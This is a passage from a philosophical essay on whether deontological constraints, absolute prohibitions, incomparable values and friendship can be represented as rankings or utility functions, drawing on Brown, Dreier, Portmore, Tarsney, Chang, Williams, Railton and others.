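To prove that the conditions are enough, Brown ranks one outcome at least as high as another whenever choosing it would be right if those were the only two options. The condition that there are no dilemmas ensures that any two outcomes can be compared. This condition and dominance together also rule out circular rankings, because if three outcomes were ranked in a circle, every option would be wrong when a person had to choose among all three.

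Sider's two rankings violate dominance. Suppose the van is worth 1 to Abe and 1 to Dora on Sunday, and they could share it without loss. Abe may share it or give it all to Dora, but he may not keep it to himself, because sharing is better on both rankings. If sharing becomes impossible, keeping the van and giving it to Dora produce equal totals, so he may keep it. Keeping the van is therefore wrong in the first choice and permissible in the second, even though giving it to Dora is available and permissible in both.

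The constraint against breaking promises violates agent neutrality, because it gives Abe and Bert different aims. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that Abe's breach can score differently for Abe and for Bert. But nobody chooses between an outcome for Abe and an outcome for Bert, so many ways of ranking one against the other fit the theory equally well. Brown concludes that constraints give each person something different to maximize, and that there is no single good for everyone. Abe can still use the model, since he needs only his own ranking, but he can't claim to be making the world as good as possible.

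A theory of absolute rights can also produce dilemmas. If Abe has promised the van for Saturday to both Dora and Ed, and breaking a promise is always wrong, then he acts wrongly whether he lends it to Dora, lends it to Ed or leaves it in the garage. A complete ranking of these three outcomes has at least one at the top, and a consequentialist would permit Abe to choose it.

Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, and that he claims only to match plausible ones. Martin Peterson suggested a circular ranking instead, in which each of the three outcomes ranks below another. That would make every option wrong, but the model cannot use it because no set of numbers can represent a circular ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the converse difficulty, that no ranking without circles could match a theory which held that A is morally better than B, B than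 C, and C than A.

Brown thinks these failures help consequentialists, because if every theory fitted the recipe, the claim that an act is right when it maximizes the good would be uninformative. He also thinks consequentialists are right to rule out dilemmas.

### What "good relative to me" could mean

Once the ranking differs from person to person, it is unclear what it ranks. Mark Schroeder (not S. Andrew Schroeder, who made the argument about consequentializing) objects that people understand "good" and "good for me" but have no ordinary idea of "good relative to me". "Good relative to me" can't mean "good for me", since keeping a promise may leave Abe worse off. Schuessler (2020) explains in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* that it can't mean "good in my opinion" either, because then people who saw things differently could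 exempt themselves from the constraint.

The objection matters because the ranking was supposed to preserve an attractive idea, that it is always permissible to do what is best. If "best relative to me" is a term philosophers invented, nobody before them was attracted to the idea that I may always do what is best relative to me. Dreier accepts that "best relative to me" is a theoretical term, like "electron", whose meaning comes from its role in the theory. Michael Smith defines what is best relative to a person as what she has most reason to desire. Portmore avoids the word "good" and refers only to what a person ought to prefer.

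Emet doubts that these definitions help. He assumes that the worse an outcome is, the more it deserves our disfavour. Under Abe's multiplier, Abe's own wrongdoing would then deserve far more of his disfavour than the same wrong by someone else, which Emet thinks overestimates Abe's importance. He points out that nobody accepts the corresponding claim about good deeds. He says you would be "a glory-monger" if you insisted on helping a stranger yourself when Jane could do it slightly better.

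Emet agrees that a parent has special reason to prefer that her own child flourishes, because caring about the child's welfare is part of a parent's duty. But constraints don't seem to work this way. If you foresee that Jane will break both legs on a trip, and you could keep her at home by breaking one of them, it seems wrong to do so against her will, even though she would be better off. The constraint protects her claim that you not injure her, and Emet argues that such claims concern what people do, not what they prefer. Similarly, Dora can demand that Abe lend her the van, but she has no claim over which outcome he secretly prefers.

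Portmore agrees that a preference for clean hands would be self-centred, but denies that his theory needs one. In a case he adapts from Emet, you have given Valentino two units of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one unit each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then obtain two units of antidote, enough to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who wanted above all not to be a murderer would save Valentino. Portmore can rank saving the other two higher, because you have already wronged Valentino by poisoning him and only the number of deaths is still undecided.

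That is a good answer to the charge of self-concern, but it leaves open Emet's other question of why Abe should prefer two breaches by others to one of his own at all. Portmore appeals to special responsibility, but responsibility for one's own acts seems to be a reason to act in a certain way. The two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to prefer an outcome.

### The same ranking, seen in the first person

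Howard proposes keeping the ordinary word "good" and a single ranking for everyone, but making the outcomes themselves depend on the agent's point of view. He compares this to two people at lunch, one with a menu of soups and the other with a menu of sandwiches. They order different things, but they can still agree about what is good to eat.

His argument begins with expected outcomes, which depend on how a person thinks of things as well as on how things are. Lois Lane needs someone to save the world and has enough phone battery for one call. She doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Suppose she gives a rescue attempt by Superman a utility of 10 and one by Clark a utility of 1, and is 99 per cent sure of reaching the one she calls. Calling Superman then has an expected value of 9.91, and calling Clark has one of 1.09. It makes sense for her to treat these as different outcomes,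 even though the same man would turn up either way.

Howard thinks there is a similar difference between "I break my promise" and "Abe breaks his promise", even when Abe is the one thinking both. Everyone can accept a ranking in which "I break my promise" scores −30 and a breach by someone else scores −10. Only Abe can think of Abe's breach in the first person, so the lower score affects only Abe's choice. The proof about Abe, Bert and Carl then fails, because it assumed that the outcome Abe must avoid is the same one that Bert might have to prevent. Howard thinks Brown overlooked this possibility. He leaves time aside, but suggests that "now" could be treated the same way as "I".

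The arithmetic is the same as in Sen's version, and Howard accepts that the two are closely related as formal systems. His version gives "good" an ordinary meaning, but he has to hold that a breach is worse because of how someone thinks of it. He replies that constraints are odd in this way in any theory. The rule "It is wrong that anyone kills" can't guide a person who knows that someone will kill no matter what she does. To guide her, the rule has to mean that it is wrong that she herself kills.

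Howard shows that a shared ranking of outcomes is consistent with constraints, but he doesn't try to show independently that first-person breaches are worse. The extra badness he assigns to them disappears from anyone else's point of view, so an official adding up outcomes for a whole population could not include it.

### Dora's complaint

Agreement about Saturday doesn't settle whether the ranking explains what Abe owes Dora. Schuessler compares a ranking that only reproduces verdicts to Ptolemy's astronomy, which for centuries predicted the positions of the stars as well as its rival did but didn't explain them as well. He thinks people who accept constraints value everyone's truthfulness equally, but disagree with consequentialists about who is responsible for what. On his account, Abe is responsible for keeping his promise to Dora, and Bert and Carl are responsible for keeping theirs.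 Abe is not to blame if they break their promises and he could have prevented it only by breaking his own.

Dora breaks no promise whatever Abe does, so she counts each breach at −10. Apart from her need for the van, she should prefer that Abe break his promise to her, since that means one breach instead of two. The multiplier depends on who made the promise, but not on who received it. A modeller could give extra weight to breaches against oneself, and Dora would then prefer, as Abe does, that he keep his promise. But the modeller would be adding that weight because Dora has a right to the van, so the weight could not explain why she has that right.

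Portmore's fuller theory does begin with Dora, as the similar defence of Maya's visit began with Tom. On this theory, Abe ought to prefer keeping his word because he owes Dora respect, which explains why letting her down wrongs her in particular. But most of this explanation comes before the ranking, and a believer in side constraints could accept nearly all of it. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, argues that such a person can even adopt the ranking, while holding that Abe should keep his promise for a reason other than where keeping it ranks.

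The two accounts differ when a large enough good is at stake. Joe did the right thing when he let Mark down, and Portmore can explain why he should regret it, since he failed to achieve an aim he ought to have. But Joe would also regret losing a deposit on a hired lorry, so regret alone doesn't explain why he owes Mark an apology. To explain that, Portmore has to appeal to Joe's duty to Mark, because the score of −30 measures only how much it took to outweigh that duty. Portmore also rejects Kant's view that a person's worth is beyond any exchange, because it would forbid using one person as a mere means even to save billions, whereas for Nozick the point of having a right was to rule out such exchanges.

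## Putting numbers on values people refuse to trade

In Abe's ranking, preventing four breaches by other people was enough to outweigh Dora's right to the van. Someone who thinks no number of prevented breaches could be enough will reject any figure a modeller gives to the breach. Other people refuse to compare certain things at all, such as a friendship and a sum of money. Whether the model can represent these refusals depends on the conditions a ranking must meet to be turned into a utility function.

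### Four conditions on a ranking

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a theorem about preferences between gambles. If a person's preferences meet four conditions, she chooses as though she were maximizing expected utility on some scale. Each condition seems to conflict with something people value.

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom, where neither option may seem better and they may not seem equal either.
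- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Someone may think that enough lost legs outweigh a death, enough lost fingers outweigh those legs, and enough headaches outweigh those fingers, but that no number of headaches outweighs a death.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who would accept no chance at all of killing a person in order to cure a headache has no such gamble.
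- Independence: her preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If Dora and Ed have equal claims to Abe's van on Sunday, he may not mind which of them gets it, yet prefer tossing a coin to simply picking one, although the condition implies that the toss is no better.

The conflict with independence is easy to remove if outcomes include how they came about. "Ed gets the van after a fair toss" and "Ed gets the van because Abe picked him" are then different outcomes, and Abe can score the first higher. A fuller description helps less with completeness or continuity, because it doesn't supply a missing comparison or a trade-off that someone refuses to specify.

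### Infinitely bad acts

Philosophers often test absolute prohibitions on a choice between one person's death and mild headaches for any number of others. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Seth Lazar gives a reason to think that no number of headaches could outweigh the death. Anyone with a headache would have a duty to put up with it if that saved a stranger's life, so none of them has a claim to relief at the stranger's expense, and adding more people with headaches doesn't create one.

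If each headache adds the same amount of badness, a death can be worse than any number of headaches only if its utility is minus infinity. Martin Smith (2025) shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that this causes problems, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but carry a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, respectively. All three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the model permits any of them. It also forbids a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because there is a tiny chance of a fatal accident.

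Infinite values don't work for promises either. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise the person has forgotten. If breaking a promise is infinitely bad, almost every act is forbidden. If keeping one is also infinitely good, most acts have some chance of doing both, and their expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

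### A limit on risk

An absolutist could instead forbid an act only when the risk of violating the prohibition exceeds some limit. The limit has to be below certainty, because hardly anything is certain and the prohibition would otherwise almost never apply. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that any such limit fails when acts are combined.

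In their example, two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You have a rifle and can stop either skier only by shooting him. You believe that you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently, and you aren't sure which kind these skiers are. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each skier ought to be shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − (0.96 × 0.96), or 7.84 per cent, so you must not shoot both.

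Huemer applies the argument to courts. A judge who convicts whenever the chance of innocence is 4 per cent stays within the limit each time. After a hundred such convictions, the chance that she has punished at least one innocent person is about 98 per cent. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, it seems wrong to run a system that one knows will punish innocent people.

One reply is that rights belong to individuals. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued in 2008 that each skier has a right not to face too high a risk, but the two have no further right as a pair, so you may shoot both. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, answers with a single patient who needs three treatments. If each has an independent 4 per cent chance of harming her, the combined risk is 11.5 per cent, and one person bears all of it. Lee-Stronach accepts that Smith and Jackson are right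 about one type of absolutist theory, but argues that few if any philosophers hold one.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to explain where a limit could come from in the first place. Suppose you have tickets for a big game this afternoon, and vaguely remember promising your friend Petunia that you would help paint her house. Give the game a value of 20 and painting a value of 5, if there was no promise. If there was one, keeping it is worth plus infinity and breaking it minus infinity. Expected utility is useless here, but you can still compare how likely each option is to reach a given level of value. If the chance that you promised is exactly one half, the comparison looks like this:

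| Chance of an outcome worth at least | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plus infinity | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some, so there is no good argument for the game. If the chance of a promise falls to 0.49, the game is more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, by 0.51 to 0.49, and the argument no longer applies. The limit of one half therefore follows from the reasoning and doesn't have to be chosen. But it is very lax for serious wrongs. A judge who relied on this argument alone could punish someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats the limit as a minimum and leaves absolutists free to argue for stricter ones.

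Tarsney deals with the skiers by treating "shoot both" as two choices, one about each skier and each within the risk limit, rather than one choice with a combined risk. He says this holds even if you could hit both with a single bullet. But if that bullet were your only option, so that you had to shoot both or neither, you would face one choice with the combined risk, and might have to let twenty people die. Whether you may fire that bullet would then depend on whether you could have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks absolutists have no less counterintuitive way to avoid the problem.

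### Strict priority

A strict priority ordering avoids infinity by keeping two scores instead of one. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). Headaches count only when options tie on deaths, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The doctor's three drugs now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so she must give the third. People have held such orderings about many things, and Huemer mentions Cardinal Newman, who thought a single venial sin worse than any amount of worldly suffering.

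No utility function can reproduce this ordering once risk is involved. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard argument in 1954, and it applies to the pharmacy example. For each probability of death, there are two acts, one that cures the headache and one that doesn't. A single scale must leave a gap between their values, and the gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, because an act with a lower chance of death always ranks higher. Every gap on a number line contains a fraction, so each probability would need a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

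The ordering still forbids the drive to the pharmacy, because (0, −1) ranks above (−0.00000001, 0). Martin Smith, following Lee-Stronach, considers ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a set level, such as one in 5 million. The verdict then depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If my friend takes one of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, the chance of taking a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if taking each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and all ten fall below the level for being ignored. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

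Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility. Lee-Stronach's thesis sets out a version in which saving a life is worth 10 and each additional cured headache adds less than the last, so the total for headaches approaches 10 but never reaches it. No number of cured headaches is worth a life, and every score is finite. If a donor could spend $1,000 either on curing ten thousand headaches, worth about 5, or on a 1 per cent chance of saving a life, worth 0.1, the donor should cure the headaches.

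Suppose she receives another $1,000. If the headaches she has already cured count towards the total, curing more is worth only about 0.001, and she should try to save the life. If they don't count, she should cure headaches again. But if every choice starts from zero, she could do more good by paying in instalments, even though the same people would get the same aspirin. If all past cures count, the value of an aspirin today depends on every headache anyone has ever cured. Lazar has suggested counting past donations only when the same people would benefit again, since they have already had their turn.

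This model never favors curing the headaches over saving a life when the results are certain, but it does favor curing them over some chances of saving one. If a thousand donors follow it, they will on average give up ten lives to cure headaches. Lazar himself asks whether absolutists who make such concessions to risk abandon their view in the long run. Tarsney thinks a theory of duties loses most of what made it distinctive if it uses finite scores. The concession does match how people live, since almost everyone who thinks a life is beyond price still accepts the risk of a fatal accident when driving to the shops.

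### Two careers

Values can be ranked even if they have no common measure. A strict priority ordering, for example, ranks every pair of outcomes involving deaths and headaches without giving the two a shared unit. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without a real loss. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on Berlin to argue that no utility function can represent human values completely, but the lack of a common measure is not enough to show this.

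Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used a further argument, based on a small improvement. Suppose Leila can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and after months of thought neither career seems better to her. If they were exactly equal, raising the lawyer's salary by £500 a year would make law the better choice. Leila prefers law with the rise to law without it, but she still doesn't prefer law to music, so the two careers were not equal, even though neither was better.

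Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared, but that people need a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". A utility function cannot represent either view, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

Leila may not know which career is better, in which case a small rise would not help her tell, just as an extra gram does not help someone guess which of two distant boulders is heavier. Chang replies that someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea is in as good a position as anyone to know which she likes more, yet she may still like neither more, even if the coffee is made slightly better. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness, so that it is neither true nor false that law is better. The argument doesn't rule this out, but vagueness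 would not give Leila a single utility function either, because she would have many, each with a different point at which law becomes better.

### Trading down by accident

Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in a person's preferences can lead her to make trades that leave her worse off. Suppose Leila has the law firm's offer at the higher salary, and someone offers her the music career in exchange. She doesn't prefer either one, so she may accept. If she is then offered law at the lower salary in exchange for music, she may accept that too. She would then have a job she considers worse than the one she started with. Johan Gustafsson gave the fullest version of this argument in 2022, and used completeness to argue for the other three conditions.

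Leila could have refused either of her exchanges, whereas someone with circular preferences wants to make every one. Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She has given up the higher salary, so she refuses the lower one and keeps the music career. Sami Petersen formalized this rule and showed that someone who follows it cannot be exploited in this way, even though her preferences remain incomplete.

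The rule makes Leila's choice depend on her past. Another clarinettist who had never held the better offer could accept the lower salary, though both now face the same options. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that people must choose only by what lies ahead, which rules out this difference. But if outcomes are described narrowly, without their history, people who keep promises already violate that principle, since Abe's choice on Saturday depends on what he told Dora on Monday. If outcomes are described broadly, they include Leila's history, and taking the lower salary after giving up the higher one can count as worse. Either way, a defender of promising has little reason to accept the principle in the form needed to fault Leila.

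The danger of being exploited may also be small in practice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* wondered why, if people lack utility functions, nobody on the forum had got rich by exploiting them. He answered that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use these replies to argue that a rational agent need not be an expected utility maximizer. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then compares those values as far as the context allows, and finally chooses using the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete. Leila's table would have one column for income and another for music,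 and might have no total.

Their main concern is the design of AI systems. An assistant that had to rank everything might steer people towards one career before they had formed a preference. One that added up scores across many tasks would also have an incentive to push its user towards easy tasks. They suggest giving an assistant complete preferences within each task and none between tasks, though they say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

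Spizzirri objects that leaving gaps only postpones the problem, because a system that acts must still choose. It will have to apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. This is a fair objection if the model is supposed to tell Leila what to do, but a weaker one if it is only supposed to represent her values. If she takes up the clarinet, she has chosen music without judging it better, so a model that records the gap describes her more accurately than one that ranks music slightly higher.

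### What people do when asked to trade

These arguments take people's refusals at face value. Psychologists have tested how people respond when asked to make or judge a trade they regard as forbidden. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital director who had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Other participants read that the director had one liver for two dying boys.

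Participants thought better of a hospital director who agonized over which of two boys to save, but worse of one who took a long time to choose between saving a boy and saving money, even if he chose the boy. Tetlock calls the second kind of choice a taboo trade-off. People can lose moral standing merely by thinking about a price, which gives them a reason to say "never" in public whatever their private ranking. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence that they value something infinitely or rank it strictly above everything else.

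Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied refusals with more at stake in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They described hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the respondent's side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some versions added a large material benefit, and others had the opposing side give up something it held sacred. Among people who had said they could never compromise on the issue, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, and the opponents' symbolic sacrifice reduced it.

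Neither a very high price nor a strict priority predicts this. If the land had a high price, the money would cover a small part of it. If the land had strict priority, the money would make no difference, or at most make one bad deal slightly better than another. The money seems to have turned a painful concession into a sale, much as a payment can weaken a person's sense of duty. A modeller can give "we sold it" its own low score, but only after learning that respondents see the deal that way.

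The respondents were also answering an interviewer about hypothetical deals in a real conflict, so they had reason to sound immovable. Bargaining explains why they might hold out for more, but not why an extra benefit would make them angrier. Shame at being bought would explain the anger, and they could feel it privately as well as worry about their reputation. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that many people who called a value absolute would still trade it when the harm was small or improbable enough, or after they had tried to think of exceptions. So people often state their refusals more firmly than they hold them, but the refusals aren't merely for show.

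Raz argued that refusing to exchange a friend's company for money is part of what it is to be a friend. Maya might stay away from her friend Tom one evening to finish work that pays £200, and still be insulted if someone offered her £200 to stay away. She has no secret price. The model can score the two evenings differently, but to decide by expected utility she would also need to know whether £2,000 or £200,000 would be enough. On Raz's account, treating that as an open question already diminishes the friendship.

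## Loyalty and the motive behind an act

Suppose Maya's table now favours visiting Tom in hospital so strongly that no sum of money could reverse the result. She goes, and Tom asks why she came. If she answers that the visit had the highest score, he may be hurt, even though he doesn't dispute the score and is glad of the company.

Stocker's dutiful hospital visitor gave a similar answer. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) drew a general lesson from such cases about what he called "schizophrenia", a split between what a person values and what moves her to act. Suppose Maya believes that only the total amount of good in the world matters. If that total is what moves her, she isn't really Tom's friend, and the world lacks a good that her theory tells her to count. If Tom himself moves her, she has the friendship, but her motive doesn't match her theory.

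### Affection at a distance

Railton describes John, whom everyone regards as a model husband. When a friend praises his care for his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. He is also fond of her, he says, so it is no great burden. All of this is true, but Anne might have hoped to hear that he did it at least partly for her sake, and in John's account she is simply the person he is best placed to help.

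Railton's other example involves no calculation. Helen supports her oldest friend, Lisa, through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that they had agreed long ago to stick together. Railton thinks Lisa could find this chilling too. Maya would therefore gain little by replacing her table with a list of the duties of friendship. In both examples, one person responds to a general principle rather than directly to the other person, and treats affection as one more fact in applying it.

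A modeller might respond by giving a high score to acts done out of affection. Railton calls this kind of remedy "too little too late", because the problem lies in how morality requires people to look at things, not just in which things they must look at.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. He saves her because she is his wife and because morality allows a husband to put his wife first in such an emergency. Williams thought the wife might have hoped that his only reason would be that she was his wife, and he called the added thought about what morality allows "one thought too many".

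The husband saved the right person, his wife, so a better ranking of outcomes would not help him. Williams's complaint goes beyond the time wasted on thinking in an emergency, because Williams was describing the man's motive "fully spelled out". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that Williams thought the rescue needed no backing from a general rule, and that the wife's place in her husband's life justified it for him.

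The extra thought is sometimes appropriate. If the man were a lifeguard on duty, he would need to think about whether he was allowed to swim past a drowning stranger to reach his wife. But most people have no such professional duty when they help a spouse, and Williams objected to moral theories that treat them as if they did.

### The attack on integrity

Williams made his broader charge against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended the theory. In one of Williams's two examples, George can take a job developing weapons of mass destruction, which he abhors. If he refuses, his family will stay poor and a keener scientist will do the work. In the other, Jim, a visitor to a South American town, learns that soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain will release nineteen if Jim shoots one.

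A utilitarian holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, although readers often treat both cases as counterexamples. He objected to how a utilitarian reaches the answer. George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons, and a utilitarian would have him treat that commitment as one satisfaction among many and give it up because of what somebody else will do. Williams wrote that this makes a person "a channel between the input of everyone's projects", his own included, and a decision that produces the best result. He called it an attack on integrity, in the old sense of wholeness.

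Williams included people among the things someone can be committed to, so his charge applies to Maya as well. A utilitarian would weigh her friendship with Tom together with everyone else's concerns, and a change in the lives of people she has never met could make the calculation favor abandoning him. The utilitarian may reply that the calculation can include the misery she would feel at abandoning him. Williams answered that once someone is prepared to look at a deep commitment in that way, the argument is already over.

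Railton thinks Williams gives existing commitments too much protection. People often form their deepest projects when they are young, from whatever their family and class happened to value, and they give up some autonomy if they never examine those projects. He points out that women's demands for equality disrupted the projects of many men. If disrupting someone's projects were a decisive objection to a moral demand, the objection would favour people who are already comfortable. He also argues that how much morality disrupts a life depends on the state of the world. If a country has good public disaster relief, for example, its citizens need not drop everything when there is a flood.

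### Railton's reply

Railton's solution starts with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional tells him to think less about winning and to devote himself to the game. He does, plays better, and comes to love tennis for its own sake. He would have abandoned the new approach if his results had got worse, but his love of the game is still real.

A consequentialist can treat love in the same way. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading the life that does most good, but not to deciding by calculation. His example is Juan, who says of his wife, "I love Linda. I even like her," and adds that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, that nobody could have one if everyone kept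 asking who was in greatest need, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out. He also accepts that he can't always put his family first.

Juan meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He does not usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible. So he looks after Linda for her sake, and he examines the larger justification only when something prompts him to.

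Railton argues that Juan can love Linda for her own sake even if his devotion has conditions. Denying this, he says, confuses the structure of a commitment with its strength. A man can care about his wife and his child each for their own sake, even though he can't put both first when their needs conflict. Juan's care is direct because Linda's unhappiness by itself gives him a reason to act.

Railton then considers a harder case. Juan and Linda work in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds depressed, and he makes an extra trip to see her. He knows the fare could have helped Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would have done more good even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton says Juan acted wrongly. But Juan would have stayed at home and donated the money only if he had been less devoted to Linda, and a less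 devoted Juan might have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his lifetime. He may therefore be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do wrong.

This mostly passes the motives test. Juan comes because Linda is unhappy, and he has nothing to hide from her. But his theory implies that one of his more loving acts is wrong, though Railton adds that "wrong" here means only that a better act was available. Williams doubted that anyone could both live a life from the inside and justify it from outside, because a person cannot step away from everything that gives her life meaning and then assess its value. Railton thinks people move between the two points of view all the time, and that doing so can be part of a mature commitment.

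### Friendship with a condition attached

Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the problem lies in the condition on which Juan stays married, not in his motives, where Railton looks for it. Railton's Juan does not act for the sake of the greater good, but he stays only as long as the marriage serves it. Cocking and Oakley hold that the conditions that govern a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is.

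Suppose a man has lunch with Tom every week, enjoys his company and never thinks about business at the table. But he would stop coming if Tom changed jobs and was no longer a useful contact. His motives at lunch are as warm as anyone's, yet Tom would probably not call him a friend if he knew the lunches depended on his job.

William Wilcox argued in 1987 that it is psychologically unworkable to combine Railton's condition with the best kind of friendship, in which each person values the other for who she is and not as a means to something else. Badhwar (1991), in *Why it is wrong to be always guided by the best*, makes the stronger claim that the two are logically incompatible.

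But all friendships have some conditions. Railton notes that moral character often matters to people's commitments, and says his critics need to show that Juan's particular conditions would ruin his marriage. Many people would leave a spouse who turned out to be cruel, and nobody concludes that they never loved him. But cruelty is something the spouse has done. Juan's condition also depends on facts that have nothing to do with Linda, such as how many villages lack wells and how much a well costs. He could leave her even if neither she nor her behavior had changed. I think this difference gives Cocking and Oakley's objection its force, and Railton doesn't remove it by pointing out that commitments can be both conditional and real.

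Mason (1998), in *Can an Indirect Consequentialist Be a Real Friend?*, applies the consequentialist test to a person's general disposition to be a friend. If Maya were ready to drop any friend who did more harm than good, her friends would sense it and she would lose most of what friendship offers. She should therefore acquire the disposition and ask only whether it does more good than harm, not whether Tom does. Mason allows that someone might have to give up the disposition altogether. In Mason's example, Sam catches a disease that makes him violent and a compulsive liar.

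Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, thinks Mason's account protects friendships too strongly. He cites Robert Card's objection about a friend who is drawing you into crime and drug use, and whom you can't help by staying. On Mason's account, you could leave this friend only by giving up friendship in general. Woodcock adds the case of a friend who asks for help in embezzling money from innocent investors. Matthew Tedesco replied that such people are not friends in the sense that makes friendship valuable. Woodcock does not think this definition solves the problem so easily, because the friend someone relies on for emotional support may also ask him to do something wrong.

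Woodcock recommends that a consequentialist review particular friendships often enough to avoid indefensible loyalty, but not so often that she becomes incapable of commitment. He gives no formula for how often, and says it depends on difficult facts about people. His main worry is that the argument from burnout justifies some relationships much better than others. Children probably need devoted carers to grow into adults who notice other people's needs at all, but a wide circle of acquaintances is harder to justify while strangers are in dire need.

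Woodcock gives the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader as a warning. Nader worked for public causes for more than fifty years with few close relationships and no sign of burning out. In 1977 he publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, a former colleague who had joined the government, because she supported giving carmakers more time to fit air bags. He later said that personal loyalty came second to saving people on the highway. Woodcock accepts that Nader may be unusual, and notes that he grew up in a stable and caring family. But if Maya resembled Nader, the argument from burnout would no longer give her a reason to keep Tom.

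In *Friendship and consequentialism*, Conee (2001) rejects all these objections and holds that consequentialism encourages its reasonable followers to be "tremendously good friends". That may be true of most of them most of the time. But Tom's sister, who must decide whether she can leave him in Maya's care, would also want to know what might prompt Maya to review the friendship.

### Giving friends extra weight

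Much of this trouble comes from counting everyone's welfare equally. An agent-relative ranking like Abe's, which differs from person to person, would let Juan give Linda's welfare ten times the weight of a stranger's. The extra trip could then be right, and he would no longer have to regard it as a lapse. His marriage would also depend less on the price of wells, although a large enough need elsewhere could still outweigh the marriage.

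However, John could adopt the same ranking and say that he looks after Anne because her welfare carries a weight of ten. The weight changes which act ranks highest, but Anne was not complaining about that. A ranking answers her complaint only if it records a direct concern for her that John already has, in which case the number describes his love and he doesn't need to consult it. If he looks after her because of the number, he is still distant from her.

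More ambitiously, a modeller could score the motive itself. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, replies to T. M. Scanlon, who had used friendship to argue that some values are not simply states of affairs for people to promote. Hurka holds that friendship can itself be a good to be promoted, consisting in appropriate attitudes to the good and bad things in a friend's life. For Maya, this might mean being distressed by Tom's pain and pleased by his recovery. Since a broad outcome includes her reasons for acting, a modeller can rank "she visits because she is worried about him" above "she visits because of the score".

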